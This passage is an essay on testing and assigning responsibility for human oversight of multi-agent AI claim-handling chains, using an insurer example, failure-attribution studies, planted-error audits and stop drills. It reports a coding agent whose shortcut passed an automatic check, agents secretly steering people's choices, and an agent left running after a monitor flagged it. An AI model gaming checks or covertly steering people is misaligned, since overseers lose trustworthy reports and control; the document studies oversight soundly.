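One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misjudged the situation partly because a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been signaled to close. The insurance reviewer is in a similar position when a summary includes the assessment agent's finding but omits the policyholder's account.

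A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road while the safety driver was watching a programme on a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, although federal investigators faulted its supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against their inattention. The driver was at fault, but so was the company, which had designed a monotonous job that depended on constant attention.

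Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis in which Fink raises the same danger under Article 14. The overseer could become a "liability sponge" for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing, and the organisation could relax its other safeguards because a person is watching.

Establishing who must pay is easier. The policyholder's contract is with the insurer, which owes the money whichever agent or employee made the mistake. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, also makes software producers liable for defects without proof of fault. Nannini and colleagues expect that breaking the AI Act's requirements will be strong evidence of a defect. But the directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, not purely financial losses, so it would not help a customer whose only loss is an unpaid claim.

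### Finding the agent and step behind a failure

In 2025 Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could work out what had gone wrong in a chain. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They defined the decisive step as the earliest one that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

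The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than guessing. Models were generally better at finding the agent when they read the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when they read it one entry at a time.

Later that year, Alva West and colleagues improved on this by having the model propose a hidden cause for the failure, suggest a correction and predict whether it would have worked. In logs from automatically generated systems, the model found the right step 47.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for their baseline. In the more complex logs from hand-built systems, the rate rose from 12.1% to 29.3%. Today's models may do better, but at these rates an investigator who accepted the model's answer would blame the wrong step more than half the time.

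Rerunning the chain gives stronger evidence than reading its log, because it tests a correction instead of predicting its effect. But defining the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction succeeds can still mislead. In the insurer's reruns, correcting the extraction agent's entry left one refusal in 20, while attaching the policyholder's form left four. Before the extraction agent wrote anything, the orchestrator had planned to leave out the form. If four refusals in 20 counts as a success, the orchestrator's step is the decisive one under this definition, even though correcting the extraction agent's entry left fewer refusals.

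Naming one step gives an engineer somewhere to start, but it is a poor way to divide responsibility because both steps needed fixing. It also identifies only an agent, so the insurer still has to find out which people could have changed that agent's behaviour and what they knew.

### What a named owner must know and be able to do

A company can assign responsibility by writing a name on a chart, but whether that is fair depends on what the person knows and can control. The tracing condition from the weapons debate covers only what a person is in a position to understand. For blame to be fair, the person must also have had a reasonable chance to prevent the harm.

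Before any harm occurs, the owner of the insurer's chain therefore has to know, or be able to find out, not only the monthly totals but also what each agent receives and leaves out, how often it makes mistakes, and what the reviewers see. By then, they also need the authority and budget to change the agents, add reviewers and suspend the chain without needing agreement from someone whose bonus depends on the chain's speed.

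| Person | What they could know | What they could do | What they can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims director | How the chain handles claims and where it fails | Change the plan, add staff or stop the chain | The design and the errors it predictably lets through |
| Engineer of the extraction agent | That the agent shortens causes to a phrase | Fix the entry or warn the director | Ignoring or concealing a known weakness |
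| Reviewer who sees only the summary | That the agents found a gradual leak | Hold the letter | Approving it unread, but not missing the burst |
| Reviewer who sees the form | That the pipe burst | Hold the letter and correct the entry | Careless work, but not every missed error |

The last row matters because even careful people miss things. Under the insurer's plan, three customers a day still receive a wrongful refusal, or 750 over 250 working days. A single miss is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer was careless. The director accepted the plan knowing it would miss some wrongful refusals, and should answer for those 750 even though nobody could predict which customers they would be.

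Answering for a decision is also different from deserving blame for it. It is fair to ask a director who took over the chain yesterday to explain the water-damage refusal, pay the claim and correct the record, but unfair to blame them for the original design. Blame becomes fair if they learn about the shortened entries and leave them in place. If they ask for money to fix the problem and the board says no, the board shares responsibility for the next claim that is wrongly refused.

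## Testing whether the oversight works

The insurer's plan assumes that reviewers who see the policyholder's form will catch 75% of wrongful refusals, leaving three a day to get through. Nobody has tested that assumption, and the reviewers' signatures can't confirm it.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that make a person's oversight effective at reducing risk. An overseer has *causal power* if they can change the system's behaviour or its effects. They have *epistemic access* if they know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. They have *self-control* if they can decide on an action and carry it through, which an exhausted person may be unable to do. They have *fitting intentions* if they want to reduce the risk. On this account, someone who meets the first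 three conditions is morally responsible, but their oversight is effective only if they also meet the fourth.

Each condition can appear to be met when it isn't. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that doesn't work a "pseudo-option". A reviewer's intentions can fall short without any ill will. For example, a reviewer who has to write a report on every override may let a doubtful refusal pass to avoid the paperwork.

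In *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) list four components of oversight: knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three. In the agent systems they observed, builders mostly offered ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, and did less to help users understand what the agent had done.

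A computational biology laboratory tests whether coding agents can do routine research tasks in a way scientists would accept. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the result passed the automatic check. The team found the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had worked.

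In another task, an agent had to classify flies' leg movements. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which alternate when a fly walks, so a mistake that disrupted this pattern would be visible at a glance. But the plot could still look plausible if every label were attached to the wrong video frame. An agent could make that mistake by overlooking that one of the laboratory's programming languages counts from zero and another from one.

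The team also argued about how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions, because detailed instructions might "smuggle a solution" into the test. An auditor who tests reviewers has the same problem, since a test case that hints at where to look measures the effect of the hint. The fieldwork covers one laboratory, so it cannot show how common such failures are, but it shows why checking results alone is not enough.

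The two lists overlap, and an auditor can turn them into measurements.

| Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh | What the insurer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Control, timely intervention | Share of held letters that stay held, and minutes from a fault to a complete stop |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge, observation | Share of finished cases that a reviewer can reconstruct |
| Self-control | No direct counterpart | Catch rate early and late in a shift, and with and without time pressure |
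| Fitting intentions | No direct counterpart | Whether pay or targets reward approval, and whether overrides fall when each one needs a report |

Asking reviewers how much control they have is less reliable than testing it. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable and less connected to its crash when they had no meaningful choice. Their feelings matched their situation, but a reviewer whose hold button is broken may feel in control until they try to use it.

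### What an override rate can hide

Most companies already know how often their reviewers overrule the agents. Suppose a share *e* of refusals is wrong, and reviewers overturn a share *c* of the wrong refusals and a share *f* of the sound ones. Then:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Very different situations can produce the same rate, as these invented figures for the insurer's 120 daily refusals show.

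| Situation | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful refusals overturned | Sound refusals overturned | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan's assumptions | 12 | 9 | 0 | 7.5% |
| Better agents, attentive reviewers | 3 | 2.25 | 0 | 1.9% |
| Same agents, inattentive reviewers | 12 | 2.25 | 0 | 1.9% |
| Same agents, careless reviewers | 12 | 2.25 | 6.75 | 7.5% |

A fall in the share of decisions that reviewers overturn, from 7.5% to 1.9%, could mean that the agents are making fewer mistakes or that reviewers are missing more of them. A steady 7.5% is not reassuring either, because careless reviewers can reach that rate by overturning the wrong cases.

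To tell these apart, the insurer needs its own estimate of how often the agents are wrong. An experienced handler outside the review team could use the original documents to assess a random sample of refusals, without seeing what the agents or reviewers decided. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes measures of oversight for software security but reports no experiment, compares the override rate with an error rate measured this way. It concludes that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its decisions.

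That conclusion is fair over a month but not always over a day. Under the plan's assumptions, a reviewer who reads 60 refusals a day would go a day without an override less than 1% of the time. With the better agents, the reviewer would have no overrides on about a third of days.

People may also agree with an agent because it has influenced them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. People may also agree because they aren't paying attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to such inattention.

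### Planting known errors

The most direct test is to put cases with known errors into the review queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum. Clinical laboratories in the United States must process samples whose known results are withheld from them.

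AI companies have tested their automatic monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the staff who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands tested users of its coding agent, whose job differs from that of these reviewers.

At the insurer, an auditor could take a closed claim for a burst pipe, change the identifying details, delete the mention of the burst from the extraction agent's entry and rerun the later agents. The reviewer would then receive an ordinary-looking refusal with the policyholder's form attached. Software must prevent the refusal letter from being sent in every planted case, whatever the reviewer decides. The auditor should also plant sound refusals, because otherwise a reviewer could pass the test by holding every letter.

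Planted errors inflate the catch rate if they are too obvious. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 planted images from an airport. After correcting for their sampling, they found 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The average detection rate at that airport was 88%. If screeners there caught all of the unrealistic images, they caught only about 82% of the rest.

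Planting too many errors also inflates the catch rate, because people look harder for what they expect to find. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), 290 people looked for cancerous blood cells in images and got feedback on the third of the images that had known answers. When 50% of those images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms, even though 20% of the other images showed cancerous cells in both cases.

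Each of the insurer's reviewers reads about 60 refusals a day, of which six are wrong. Adding two wrong and two sound test cases a day raises the share of errors from 10% to 12.5%, which a reviewer would hardly notice. Adding ten of each would raise it to 20%. As the agents improve, the test increasingly overstates how well reviewers perform, because the planted errors raise the share of errors by a larger factor. If only 1.5 of a reviewer's 60 refusals were wrong, the same four test cases would more than double the share, from 2.5% to 5.5%.

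The type of planted error matters as much as the number. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for two rare letters among similar shapes. Planting extra examples of one letter helped them find that letter but not the other. An insurer that planted only wrong invoice totals would train its reviewers to check totals, but would not learn whether they notice a missing burst.

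Omissions may also be harder to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors. Every reviewer missed the same seven, all of which were deletions. People may do better than those models, but the insurer should still test them on omissions. Nine of its 12 wrongful refusals began with the extraction agent, so about three quarters of its planted errors should begin there too, including omissions like the missing burst.

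Even a well-designed test probably overstates the share of errors that reviewers normally catch, because people who suspect they are being tested take more care. Continually planting errors at a low rate reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

### Twenty-nine in a row

Suppose the insurer wants to claim that a reviewer catches at least 90% of errors. A reviewer whose true rate was exactly 90% would catch *n* planted errors in a row with this probability:

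P(no misses) = 0.9ⁿ

To make the claim with 95% confidence, the auditor needs this probability to be at most 5%. It is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29, so the reviewer has to catch 29 in a row. At two errors a day, that takes about 15 working days.

The auditor should decide in advance how many errors to plant and how many misses to allow. The auditor cannot restart the count after a miss, because a mediocre reviewer with enough attempts would eventually produce a perfect run. Allowing one miss requires 46 planted errors, or 23 working days, and allowing two requires 61.

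The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch an error in every case. Its result applies only to the mix of errors planted and to the one reviewer tested, so the insurer's second reviewer needs a separate test. With two planted errors per reviewer each day, plus the sound cases, testing both reviewers uses eight of the 30 daily reviews reserved for randomly chosen payments.

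A reviewer who catches 95% of errors would pass the test only 23% of the time, so a failure doesn't prove that someone is a poor reviewer. A reviewer who catches 75%, as the insurer assumes in its plan, would almost never pass. If that assumption is realistic, the insurer cannot honestly advertise a 90% catch rate.

The insurer needs to know whether the true catch rate is below 75%. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors would catch 17 or fewer of 29 planted errors only about 4% of the time, so a score that low is good evidence that the plan's assumption is wrong.

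### Reconstructing a finished case

A catch rate shows that a reviewer missed something, but not whether they could have found it. To test this, the auditor can give the reviewer a closed case and its records, and ask which entry determined the outcome, what evidence supported that entry and what would have changed the result. The auditor can then check the answer by changing that entry and rerunning the chain.

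The time this takes is also a test result. Passi and Singh describe a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, but the insurer's reviewers have four minutes per claim.

The sample should include cases the agents decided correctly. The fruit-fly result was right by luck, and a claims agent could likewise correctly refuse one claim using a method that will fail on the next.

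A reviewer can pass this test by repeating the agents' explanation, so the auditor should accept an answer only if the original documents support it. This check may still miss omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns legal documents drafted with AI, points out that a finished text doesn't show what is missing, and that the only way to find out is to redo the work. For some of the cases, the reviewer should therefore start from the policyholder's form and write their own entries before seeing the agents' entries.

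Passing this test is also weaker evidence than failing it. A reviewer who knows there is an error to find, and has an afternoon to find it, may correctly explain a case they would have approved on a busy day. If they can't explain it even then, they had no real chance of catching the error during a shift.

### Hurried and unhurried decisions

To find out whether time is the problem, the auditor can prepare 40 closed claims, half of them wrongly refused, and divide them into two matched sets. One reviewer judges the first set at four minutes a claim and the second without a limit, while the other reviewer does the reverse. Every claim then gets one hurried and one unhurried decision, and neither reviewer sees the same claim twice.

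If reviewers catch clearly more errors without the time limit, they need more time. But a test with 20 wrongful refusals can reveal only a large difference. If reviewers caught 15 of them with the limit and 18 without it, chance could easily explain the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 75% to 90%, the auditor would need about 100 wrongful refusals with the limit and another 100 without it. Because half the cases are wrong, the test is also a poor measure of the ordinary catch rate, so the auditor should use it only to compare results with and without the limit.

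If extra time makes no difference, four minutes may be enough. But the reviewer may instead lack information, as someone with only the summary would, or may not be using the extra time. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people wait before answering did not stop them from missing rare targets.

A record of which documents the reviewer opened helps show whether they missed an error because they didn't check the evidence or because they misjudged it. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 cases where it looked up the line that exposed the mistake, so its misses came from not looking. Human reviewers may also look and still misjudge, and the insurer would need a different remedy for each problem.

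### Drilling a stop

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against treating the existence of a takeover button as proof of effective control. A drill tests both the button and the people who must use it. The auditor introduces a harmless fault, such as a batch of marked test payments with the wrong amount, and starts timing when the fault begins rather than when someone raises the alarm. The drill ends when every agent has stopped and the pending payments are frozen.

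Recording each stage separately shows where the delay occurs. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but nobody ended the run for another two and a half hours. Nearly all the delay came after the review began. At the insurer, a fault of the same length, 2.8 hours, would outlast the one-hour hold on payments, and about 225 wrong payments would go out.

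A drill can mislead if everyone knows it is coming, or if it takes place on a quiet morning with the director in the building. It should sometimes happen when the director is away and the queue is full. Even then, a reviewer risks nothing by stopping the chain in a drill, but would have to explain halting real payments by mistake. A drill is therefore a better measure of how quickly people can stop the chain than of whether they would do so in a real case.

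### When to slow, move or withdraw

Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not say how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the setting. The insurer has to choose its own thresholds, and these would be reasonable.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A reviewer catches 17 or fewer of 29 planted errors, but clearly more with extra time | Slow the chain |
| A reviewer catches 17 or fewer, and extra time does not help, but the original documents or an earlier view of the case do | Move the checkpoint or change what the reviewer sees there |
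| A reviewer still catches 17 or fewer of 29 after these changes | Withdraw the agents from refusals |
| Waiting payments leave after a stop order | Suspend automatic payments until a repeat drill succeeds |

Slowing the chain means limiting how many refusals it may propose. If each review turned out to take eight minutes, the two reviewers could complete 90 a day, so the insurer would have to hire someone or let at least 30 refusals wait. If the insurer withdrew the agents from refusals, they could still pay straightforward claims, while handlers assessed every other claim from the original documents.

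The sample of refusals assessed outside the review team could change the decision. If the sample showed that the agents had improved enough to make up for weak reviewers, the insurer could justify keeping the agents for their accuracy, but it should stop describing its reviewers as the safeguard.

The insurer should write down the thresholds before the first test. Otherwise, a director could explain away a score of 16 as the result of a bad fortnight. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that the person who accepts the remaining risk be independent of the team that builds or runs the system. Somebody outside the insurer's claims department should therefore run the tests and have the authority to order the withdrawal.
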